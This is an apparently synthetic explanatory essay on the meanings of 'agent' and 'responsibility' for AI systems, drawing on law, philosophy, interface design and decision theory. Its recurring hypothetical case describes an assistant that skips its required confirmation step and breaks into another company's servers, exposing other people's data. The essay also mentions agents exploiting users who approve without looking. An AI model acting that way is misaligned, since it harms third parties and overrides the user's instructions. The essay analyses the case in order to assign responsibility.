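# Agency concepts in AI systems and who bears responsibility for their actions

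## What "agent" and "responsible" can mean

An AI agent is software, today usually built on a language model, that takes a goal from a person or organisation and carries out steps toward it with tools such as a web browser or a database. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and manage calendars. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) traces the word "agent" to the Latin *agere*, "to do", and sets out its separate uses in computer science, law and industry. Philosophers have their own uses. These differences matter when an agent does damage, because people who call the same program an agent may disagree about whether it can act for someone, whether it can be blamed, and whether its maker or its user should pay.

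A hypothetical case from Singapore brings these disagreements together. In the spring of 2026, a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), convened more than twenty people from the legal community to discuss who should bear the loss when AI agents cause harm. The group worked through the case, which appears in IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). A company, Y, offers a personal assistant that operates a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. A customer, Alice, gives it access to a document with her name, phone number and credit card details. The document is stored on the servers of a cloud provider, Z. With every new task, she tells the assistant to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, such as making a purchase or opening private data that she has not already cleared.

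Alice asks the assistant to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the assistant cannot read the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get the data, although Z has taken the security measures usual in its industry. The break-in lengthens Z's outage, costs Z money, and exposes other people's documents. Some of those people later lose money to identity theft. The assistant's chain of thought (the text in which a language model works through a task before acting) shows that it considered the break-in high-impact and would normally have consulted Alice. According to that text, it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

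Y's terms of use forbid illegal activities, but they also warn that the agent may take unexpected actions and state that users remain responsible for what it does. The chain of thought is also text that the model generates, so, as IMDA cautions, it may not match the process that produced the action. Because the case is hypothetical, it isn't evidence of how often agents do such things. It is useful because everyone can agree on the facts and still disagree about who is to blame.

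### Five senses of "agent"

Whether Alice's assistant is an agent depends on what the speaker means by the word. To an interface designer, an agent is a delegate, a program that the user treats as an assistant by handing it a task instead of working the buttons herself. Alice leaves the booking form to Y's product, which is enough to make it an agent in this sense. People can use the word this way without taking a view on what goes on inside the program. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper for software engineers, likewise distinguishes "agentic AI" as a technical term from agency in the philosophical sense.

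Computer scientists more often use "agent" to mean a system that pursues goals, and many treat agency as a matter of degree, though decision theorists have stricter definitions. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, attaching an expected value to possible actions, choosing among them, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has some of these capacities, and an AI assistant that looks for another way to get data when the usual one fails has more.

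Philosophers often reserve the word "agent" for a being open to praise and blame. In the tradition described in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), such a being acts intentionally, which means that one can ask why it acted and answer by giving its reasons. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that most philosophers deny this kind of agency to AI systems, some because the systems lack consciousness and others because they lack understanding. The paper's own reason is that the systems cannot choose to act otherwise.

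In law, an agent is a party with authority to act for another, the principal, in dealings with outsiders. According to IMDA, the law of agency applies between legal persons. An AI system is not a legal person, so Alice's assistant is not a legal agent, even though it does the work of one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise says that an AI agent mirrors the function of a legal agent, but that the technical definition requires neither legal personhood nor legal authority to act.

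One can also treat agency as a standing that other people grant. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community confers when doing so solves a problem. For example, maritime law lets a court arrest and sell a ship whose owner is out of reach, and nobody has to suppose that the ship is conscious. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also bases standing on human practice, but concludes that a language model produces things for people to assess and takes no part in assessing them.

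### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" also has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer analyzes in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers, in that their safety was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in that he caused it. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible, which they could be only in the causal sense. A court held him legally responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths.

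The first question about the class booking is who or what contributed to the break-in. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. One such set consists of Alice's request, the link to her document, Z's maintenance, a model able to break into a server, a browser tool that carried out the model's clicks, the lack of any block that would have stopped it, and a weak spot in Z's defences. If any one of these had been missing, the rest would not have been enough, so each is a cause, including the maintenance. The test does not rank the causes or imply that any of them is to blame.

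Moral responsibility requires more than causing harm. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an essay on criminal law, gives the two usual conditions, control and knowledge, and illustrates them with a visitor who breaks a Ming vase. If a running child knocked him into it, he lacked control. If somebody had just put the vase behind a door he opened, he could not have known it was there. In both cases he broke the vase but is not to blame. Porter and colleagues add that a person is to blame only if they fell short of a duty or of the care people owe one another.

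People can disagree about who meets these conditions in Alice's case. Alice chose to hand over the task, but she had told the assistant to consult her, and an ordinary customer might not foresee a break-in. Y knew that agents in general do unexpected things, but may not have known that this one would attack a server. The assistant's record suggests that it knew what it was doing. Those who still refuse to blame it may argue that it lacked control because it could not have refrained in the way blame requires, or that text of this kind is not knowledge. If no party meets the conditions but someone still seems to deserve blame, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

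Accountability is a relation between parties. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines it narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*: an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. So the question about the class booking is who has to explain it, and to whom. Y might have to explain itself to a court, a regulator or Alice, and the model's developer might have to explain itself to Y. The chain of thought, however informative, is not an account in this sense, because Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability. IMDA also considers that nobody can meaningfully hold an AI agent to account for harm.

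Having to explain oneself is not yet being to blame. Someone who drives into a parked car owes its owner an explanation, to borrow another example from *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, and the explanation may clear him: the steering failed without warning, or a small boy ran into the road. Y might be in the same position if it had tested its assistant with care. (The vocabulary needs watching here, because Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for something else, namely deserving resentment or blame.)

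Z and the victims of identity theft will care most about liability, meaning who has a legal duty to compensate them or is open to punishment. Liability does not always match blame. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* cites a British offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled water, which a person can commit without any means of knowing it. Conversely, a visitor who breaks the vase through mere carelessness deserves some blame but is not guilty of criminal damage, which requires intention, knowledge or recklessness. For the class booking, liability under a fault-based rule would depend on whether Y or somebody else took too little care. Under a strict rule, it would depend only on whether the party that the law singles out had caused the harm, or had supplied something defective that caused it. Y tries to settle liability by contract through its notice that users remain responsible,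 but a contract cannot settle who caused the break-in or who deserves blame for it.

Most of these questions involve causation, but establishing what caused an outcome does not answer the others. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for both moral responsibility and liability. "The assistant did it" can therefore be true without settling who is morally responsible or liable.

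### What each party could know and control

Several firms usually help make or run an agent like Alice's, and the names for them vary. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the European Union's AI Act as distinguishing model providers, system providers and deployers. IMDA calls Y a system provider and keeps "deployer" for a business that uses an agent for its own purposes. A plainer division has five parties. The developer trains the model. The scaffold maker writes the ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The deployer offers the finished agent as a service, the user gives it tasks, and its actions may harm third parties. One company can be several of these. Y is the deployer and built most of the scaffold, while a separate firm supplied the tool that clicks in the browser.

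IMDA's working group drew up lists of what each party controls. Applied to the midnight booking, with what each could plausibly have known, they come to roughly this:

| Party | Could control | Could know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data and methods, safety tests, built-in limits on unsafe output | How reliably the model follows instructions and asks for confirmation in tests; nothing of Alice's task or Z's maintenance |
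| Scaffold maker (the browser-tool firm, and Y) | What the tools can do, access rights, blocked sites, approval steps | How the tools work; not when the model will call on them or why |
| Deployer (Y) | Tests of the complete assistant, oversight features, terms of use, warnings | How the assistant behaves in those tests and what customers typically ask of it; not each task |
| User (Alice) | The task, the data she shares, her standing instruction, how closely she watches | Her own purpose and limits; little about the model beyond Y's warning |
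| Third parties (Z, and the people whose documents leaked) | Z: its own security, and to some extent whether agents can use its service. The others: only where they keep their documents | Z: its maintenance schedule, and perhaps that agents use its service. The others: nothing about the assistant |

The parties at one end of this chain know the model, and those at the other end know the task. The technology chief of GovTech Singapore, who retold the case in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, remarked that each party controls only a part. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a rule putting the full burden on one party would make it liable for matters it could neither know about nor control. Some risks still belong naturally with one party. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that a developer can stop a model from reproducing sensitive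 training data more reliably than every downstream firm could with its own safeguards. But the two companies would dispute whether the developer is likewise responsible for a model's readiness to break into servers when time is short, or whether Y should have caught it in testing.

In practice, people often blame whoever was closest to the event. Porter and colleagues cite the Uber vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. In the class booking, the closest person is Alice, who did not help build the assistant and was asleep at the time.

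### An agent in one sense and not in another

Something can be an agent in one sense but not in another. A robot vacuum cleaner pursues a goal but does not legally represent a principal, while an arrested ship has standing in court but no goals. A corporation can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, but philosophers still disagree about whether it can be a moral agent. Fourie's typology sorts agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Of the eight combinations, he classes two as controversial, the legal and the moral agency of an individual non-human, and these are the two that would cover a single AI system. He separates them so that lawyers can discuss legal agency without first settling the question of moral agency. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) goes further by coining a separate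 word, "agenticness", for the degree to which a system has an agent's usual features, to avoid the philosophical connotations of "agency".

A system can be an agent in one sense and not in another. Alice's assistant is an agent in that it acts as a delegate in an interface and pursues goals. It is not a legal agent under IMDA's description of the law, and no community in the story has given it a standing of its own. Whether anyone could rightly blame it is disputed.

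## How interface designers use the idea of an agent

Interface designers were arguing about whether people should hand tasks to software, as Alice does, long before language models could operate a browser. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes, who led a group building software agents at the MIT Media Laboratory, had a well-known debate at two conferences in 1997. A magazine printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Shneiderman told the audience at the outset that he saw responsibility as the central issue.

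### Shneiderman and Maes in 1997

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, sees the result at once and can reverse each step. One of his examples, FilmFinder, showed 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged by year and popularity. Users could move a slider to remove films that were too long, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films were left. A similar display of 4,700 young offenders' records contained odd lines of dots, which his team first took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found drug arrests from one county on one day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

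Maes expected people with too much to do to delegate tasks to software, because computers and their users had changed. Twenty years earlier, a trained user knew where every file was because he had put it there. The Web changed all the time, nobody had organised it, and many of its users had little technical skill. She defined an agent as software that has information about a user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as those interests change. In her group's Kasbah system, a user could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and avoid lowering the price until almost two months had passed. The agent then negotiated with other people or their agents.

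Maes accepted that users give up some control when they delegate. A driver who takes a car to a mechanic leaves the mechanic to decide how to repair it, and Maes was happy to leave such details to an agent if the result was good enough and saved her time. She also wanted users to be able to bypass the agent and never to feel out of control. Shneiderman considered control more important because he thought responsibility depended on it. In his view, people can answer for their decisions when they can see what is happening and choose each step.

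They also differed on how predictable software has to be. Shneiderman pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who cannot tell what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it might have helped. He accepted adaptation that users don't see, such as a car engine adjusting itself to the temperature while the driver still turns the key and presses the pedal. Maes conceded that it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing, so she worked on tasks where errors do little harm, such as suggesting a dull web page. Her case for delegation therefore covers agents like Kasbah's, which put a few dollars at risk, but does not extend to Alice's assistant, which had her credit card details and could reach another company's servers.

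In a conference paper of the same year, *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, Shneiderman called the clear placement of responsibility for failures a critical issue and complained that advocates of agents usually avoid it. In the debate, he added that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages the press to hold the computer responsible for failures that programmers or operators cause. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, since the software runs on their behalf, but she did not see why the problem was specific to agents.

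In her written position for one of the conferences, however, printed in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), she expects cooperation with agents to replace users' complete control over the computer and their responsibility for every move it makes. The two statements are compatible if users are responsible for the decision to delegate and for their instructions, but not for each step. Maes did not say which errors users would still be responsible for, and this is what Alice and Y would argue about.

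Shneiderman came closer to an answer in a note about his camera. Maes had suggested during the debate that its autofocus was a kind of agent. At that moment Alan Wexelblat was taking pictures with it, and most came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the responsibility for not explaining how the autofocus worked. He thought Wexelblat might also be responsible as the direct user, and the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback, but he assigned no responsibility to the camera.

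By the end, Maes and Shneiderman held similar views, and both wanted users to understand and control their software. Maes called the approaches complementary and imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent highlights films that the user may like. Shneiderman thought that agents might mature by working underneath a direct manipulation interface. Maes attributed much of their remaining disagreement to the fact that Shneiderman's users were professionals with well-ordered data, while hers were untrained people on the Web.

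Neither of them brought a study that compared the two styles on the same task. Shneiderman reports in his paper that people found information faster with his displays than with queries in natural language, but that comparison did not include agents. He also mentions a seven-person test of Eager, a program that detected repeated actions and offered to continue them. He ended the debate by pleading for studies of real users doing real tasks. Arguments like theirs can show what an interface requires of its users, but not whether users behave that way. Direct manipulation requires the user to watch and recognise what she wants, while delegation requires her to describe it and notice if the result is wrong.

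### What counted as an agent

In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) feared that "agent" would become a "noise" term, and they separated a weak sense of the word from a stronger one. A weak agent runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions. It communicates with other agents or people, responds promptly to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. A strong agent has all these properties, and its builders also describe or design it using concepts normally applied to people, such as belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings mention an animated face as another way to make an agent human-like.

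*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) proposes a test for distinguishing agents from ordinary programs. It defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time. The agent pursues its own agenda, which a designer may have given it, and its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails the test because its output does not normally change its later input, and it runs once and then waits for someone to run it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects words as the user types might pass. A thermostat also passes, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as a risk of any definition.

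They noticed that people use "agent" both for one who acts and for one who acts in place of another with permission. They defined only the first, reasoning that whoever acts for another must act. Their test therefore leaves out whom the program acts for and with what permission, which is what matters most to someone like Alice. They list computer viruses among software agents.

Jeffrey Bradshaw, who edited the 1997 collection *Software Agents*, contrasted describing an agent with ascribing agency to it. The tests above are descriptions, since they list properties that a program has or lacks. Under ascription, a program is an agent if people find it useful to treat it as one. Wooldridge and Jennings illustrate this with an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch could be regarded as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone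 wants it to. This description is consistent but useless, because everyone understands how a switch works. For a complicated system, describing its behavior in terms of beliefs and wants may be the only practical way to predict it. So a program can be an agent to its customers and an ordinary mechanism to the engineer who wrote it.

In 2025 Timaite and Castelle used sociology and anthropology to take this view further in *Agents without Agency*. They argue that agency is something people attribute to a model, differently in different settings, rather than a quantity inside the model that can grow from one version to the next. The paper also points out that companies may gain from persuading the public that their models are agents, because blame could then move from the company to the neural network. Shneiderman had made the same complaint about language without suggesting a motive. Both arguments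 concern what such language might do, and only experiments can show whether it changes whom people blame.

### When software should act, ask or stay silent

Shneiderman doubted that software could easily work out what a user wants. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), accepted that its guesses would often be uncertain and asked what it should do then. His test system, LookOut, worked with the email program Outlook. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for her to correct.

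The rule behind this choice comes from decision theory. Let p be the probability that the user has a certain goal, G, given the evidence. Let A be the action that would serve the goal, and let ¬ mean "not". Each combination of action and goal has a utility, u, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how good the outcome is for the user. The expected utility of acting is

p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

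and the expected utility of not acting is

p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G).

The software should act if the first number is larger. To find the threshold, let B = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), which is the benefit of acting when the user wants the action, and let C = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), which is the cost of acting when she does not. The two expected utilities are equal when pB = (1 − p)C. If B and C are both positive, this gives the threshold

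p* = C / (B + C).

If an unwanted action harms the user nine times as much as a wanted one benefits her, the software should be at least 90% sure she wants the action before it acts.

Asking is a third option with utilities of its own. It usually beats acting when the user does not want the action, and loses to acting when she does, because a question takes time. There are then two thresholds, one between silence and asking and one between asking and acting. Suppose that an assistant reads an email about a meeting in another city and could buy a non-refundable train ticket. The utilities below are invented:

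| | User wants the ticket | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy it | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 1.0 |

If the assistant can't ask, B is 0.4 and C is 1.0, so it should buy the ticket if p is above 1.0/1.4, or about 71%. If it can ask, the same calculation for each pair of neighbouring choices gives two thresholds. The assistant should ask rather than stay silent if p is above 0.1/0.45, or about 22%, and buy rather than ask if p is above 0.9/0.95, or about 95%. If it is 90% sure, it should therefore ask.

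If the company offering the assistant thinks an unwanted ticket is only a nuisance, it might give that outcome a utility of 0.6 instead of 0. The upper threshold then falls to 0.3/0.35, or about 86%, so at 90% confidence the assistant buys without asking. If its probabilities are accurate, one in ten of the tickets it buys at that level of confidence will be unwanted, and the users will pay for them. The company could also leave the utility of an unwanted ticket at 0 but decide that questions are very annoying, and give asking a utility of 0.7 whether or not the user wants the ticket. Asking is then never the best choice, and the assistant switches from doing nothing to buying at 71%. The users and the accuracy of the predictions are the same in both examples, so whoever sets the utilities decides which errors users will bear.

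LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz observed that a threshold set directly still implies some set of utilities, so a company that tells its software to act when "confident enough" has also made a judgement about utilities, perhaps without noticing. He also let utilities vary with the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in another task, because an interruption does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because inaction does more harm.

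In Alice's case, the result of applying Horvitz's rule depends heavily on what the utilities include. The assistant's two reasons for the break-in both favour acting: the class might soon be full, and the user was asleep and unlikely to answer a question in time. The rule as Horvitz states it counts only value to the user. The losses of Z and of the people whose documents leaked have no weight unless someone adds them to the utilities or forbids some actions outright. LookOut hardly needed such additions because its mistakes were small. When it could not identify a time for a meeting, for example, it displayed the likely week.

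LookOut also had a short list of possible actions, all known in advance. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) contrast the agents of that older research tradition, which were limited but controllable, with agents built on language models, which nearly always act, but sometimes in unexpected ways. For example, if the person the user wants to meet is unavailable, such an agent may make an appointment with somebody else. A designer cannot assign a utility to a mistake that nobody has thought of. Dignum and Dignum prefer an agent that stops and asks when it has no suitable action, because then there is nothing to undo. They suggest starting from a traditional agent that checks results and using a language model only for particular parts of the work.

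### Five roles for the user

Designers can also decide in advance what role the user will play. Engineers have long graded automation in this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, each named after the user's role.

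| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, or makes suggestions | Plans and directs the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan and takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, and asks for advice and preferences | Comments, pauses the work, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential step | Approves or rejects, and supplies passwords |
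| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and one agent with the same model and tools throughout. At level 2 the user might keep the data analysis for herself and leave the reading to the agent. At level 3 the agent may ask what sort of report she would like, while at level 4 it picks a format and asks her to confirm it. (The names can mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets these roles beside an earlier scale by Morris and others, in which the "consultant" is the AI and the human calls on it.)

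Because the model and tools stay the same, autonomy in this scheme is a design decision, not a by-product of capability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out intentions, loosely understood. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. Treating autonomy as a design decision matters for responsibility, because a company that chose level 5 when level 3 was available cannot say that the technology left it no choice.

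The level also affects what a user can fairly be held responsible for. An operator who directed every step is in roughly the position Shneiderman wanted users to have. An observer can answer for starting the agent and perhaps for failing to switch it off, but she could not correct individual steps. The approver's responsibility is harder to judge. Her approval looks like a decision, but Feng and colleagues worry that users who have stopped paying attention will approve whatever appears, and that an agent whose aims conflict with theirs could exploit this. The design assumes that users look at what they approve, and usage records would be needed to find out how often they don't.

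It also assumes that the agent knows when to ask, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. Alice's standing instruction made her assistant close to a level 4 agent, but it got past the outage without asking her, as a level 5 agent would. This left her with an observer's role instead of the approver's role she was supposed to have, and she was asleep at the time.

To make such claims checkable, Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. An outside body would test an agent in a given environment and certify the highest level at which it operates, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a new tool. In the test they sketch, the agent first works on a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it does well enough. Otherwise the testers allow increasing help from a user until it succeeds. This seems to make the level depend on capability again. An agent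 that can finish a task alone but would normally consult its user might be certified at level 5, even though its designers gave it a lower level by Feng and colleagues' own definition.

### Chatbots that look like persons

Designers also choose whether an agent calls itself "I", has a human name and personality, and expresses sympathy. Shneiderman opposed all human-like interfaces. In 1997 he could point to failures such as Microsoft's Bob, which used cartoon characters as helpers, and he did not think social interfaces were the future of computing. He was wrong about their future. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT and Copilot as behaving in a human-like way through their language, emoji and voices.

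But his reasons do not depend on the forecast. He argued that a human-like display deceives users about what the machine can do, makes the machine harder to predict, and weakens users' sense that they did the work and are responsible for it. One could add that an apology from a named chatbot suggests that somebody has accepted responsibility, when the company that runs it may not have.

The case in favour is mostly practical. Horvitz thought that an agent should have the manners people expect of a helpful assistant. LookOut had an optional mode in which an animated character asked its question aloud and understood answers such as "yeah" and "go away". It waited longer if the user said "hmmm", and if no answer came it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could accept or refuse help in ordinary words, without touching the mouse. A questioner at the 1997 debate cited research at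 Stanford to argue that people will treat a talking computer as a person whatever its designers do. If so, the designers might as well follow the conventions of human conversation. Maes did not rely on this argument. She said that most agents had no face and that the most successful ones were nearly invisible.

Designers of companion chatbots also hope that human-like features will build rapport. According to *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), reviews find that such features are common but their effects are inconsistent and depend on the setting. In some counselling studies, for instance, a human-like appearance made people disclose less about themselves.

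Individual features also differ in their effects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several experiments. Araujo gave a chatbot informal language, a human name and conversational cues, and people saw it as more human-like than a machine-like version, but the design could not show which feature was responsible. Park and colleagues found that expressions of empathy made a chatbot seem more human when it was openly a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. Cohn and colleagues replaced "the system" with "I" and found no overall increase in how human it seemed. A general objection to human-like design may therefore be aimed at the wrong feature. The review advises designers to avoid unnecessary language that implies a human identity, feelings or personal opinions, especially where people rely on the information, but it does not treat every "I" as equally harmful.

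*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* makes a similar distinction. It puts a chatbot at level 3, the most deceptive level it applies to chatbots, if the chatbot's text presents it as humanlike and as having agency and a self. A chatbot that talks like a person can still be at level 1 if it corrects users who mistake it for a person.

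## How decision theory and alignment research define an agent

In decision theory, and in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, an agent is a system that pursues something. Whether a program has a face or calls itself "I" makes no difference. It is hard to define "pursue" without counting every stone and light switch as an agent.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines an agent very broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Alice's assistant meets this definition, and so does a thermostat, which also passed Franklin and Graesser's test. The book defines a rational agent more strictly, as one that picks the action it can expect to score best on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and the knowledge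 it started with. The designer normally provides this measure.

### Expected utility

A performance measure is a single number. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when one can sum up a chooser's preferences in that way. They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and assumed four things:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent.
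- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a chooser who prefers A to B still does so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

If the preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a number u(x) for each outcome x, its utility, such that the chooser prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility:

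p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Only the zero point and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. Suppose Alice likes the evening class best, the morning class less, and no class least. Suppose also that the evening class has a utility of 1 and no class has a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed place in the morning class and a 70% chance of the evening class, with no class otherwise, the morning class has a utility of 0.7. She would therefore turn down a 60% chance of the evening class for a guaranteed place in the morning class.

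The theorem does not require the decision-maker to calculate. She chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, and a machine could do the same by looking up answers in a table. The theorem also starts from preferences, which someone watching a machine does not know. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) point out in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that an observer can infer what a system wants from its behaviour only if they already know what it believes, and vice versa.

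Some alignment researchers nevertheless expect capable AI systems to resemble expected-utility maximisers, because a system that violates the axioms can lose resources for nothing. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a little for each swap until it is back where it began with less money. *There are no coherence theorems* quotes several versions of this claim and denies that any theorem establishes it. The weakest point seems to be completeness, the axiom that requires a preference or indifference between any two options. A system might prefer A to a slightly damaged A but be unable to rank either against B. It could then swap A for B, and B for the damaged A. Even without complete preferences, it can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up.

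### Why some utility function fits any behaviour

Even if capable systems came to satisfy the axioms, one could conclude very little about what they would do. Grace (2021) describes an objection by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah that starts from the observation that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that only twitches on the ground maximises a function that equals 1 if it makes exactly those twitches and 0 otherwise. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise argues that whatever a system has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

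The break-in by Alice's assistant fits a function that rewards a place in the class, but it also fits one that rewards access to other companies' servers and one that rewards this particular sequence of clicks.

McGregor and colleagues prove a version of this for systems that take inputs and give outputs step by step. They represent a system's supposed goal and beliefs together as an imaginary environment in which some event counts as success. For any deterministic system, there is such an environment in which its actual behaviour is better than any alternative. The construction is somewhat contrived, because success becomes permanently impossible as soon as the system does anything else. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real system this way would be of much use.

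Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms still rule out some behaviour once the outcomes are fixed in advance. If the outcomes are places in a class, Alice can't consistently prefer an evening place to a morning one, a morning place to none, and no place to an evening one. But if each outcome is a complete history of the world, the same choices can be consistent, because no history occurs twice. To distinguish agents from other systems, we therefore need some limit on which goals count.

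### The intentional stance, and agents against devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed usefulness for prediction as the limit on ascribing beliefs and desires to things. One can predict a thing's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, which Dennett called the physical stance, or from what its maker designed it to do, the design stance. One can also take the intentional stance by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, as Shoham did with the light switch, and predicting what a rational agent with them would do.

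Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) go through some of his examples in *Agents and Devices*. One could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but one would still have to explain its parabolic path, which Newton's laws give directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. For a game-playing computer, they use the part of AlphaGo that proposes Go moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. Alice's assistant resembles the Go program. Nobody could have predicted its clicks from its model's weights, but someone who assumed that it wanted the booking might have guessed that it would look for a way around the outage.

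Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and considers two families of explanation. In one, the triangle is a device that follows a table. The table gives the next move for each combination of what is in front of the triangle and which way it last went. There are 24 combinations and four possible moves, so there are 4²⁴ tables. In the other family, the triangle is an agent that heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error. Let M_d be the probability of the observed moves averaged over all the devices, and M_g the same for the agents. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

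P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

In principle, this solves the problem of the twitching creature. A family of explanations that could fit any behaviour must spread its probability over all of them, so it assigns very little to the behaviour that occurs.

A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, with odds of more than a hundred million to one. Another that went straight to the magenta balloon was classified as an agent, with odds of more than 900 to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent because that balloon was hard to reach. Random movement for 100 steps gave a 92% probability of a device, though neither the device family nor the agent family explained it well.

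In another case, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who allows for agents that occasionally change their goals would conclude that the triangle was almost certainly an agent, while one who considers only agents with a fixed goal would favour the device explanation. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective because the same moves lead to different conclusions depending on which explanations the observer considers. They also note that one general scheme for penalising complicated explanations might make everything look like an agent, because a device explanation has to spell out the method of planning and an agent explanation does not. They suggest penalising goals more heavily to compensate.

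### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this method. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that no goal could describe it more briefly. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might look as if it were optimising the flow of water.

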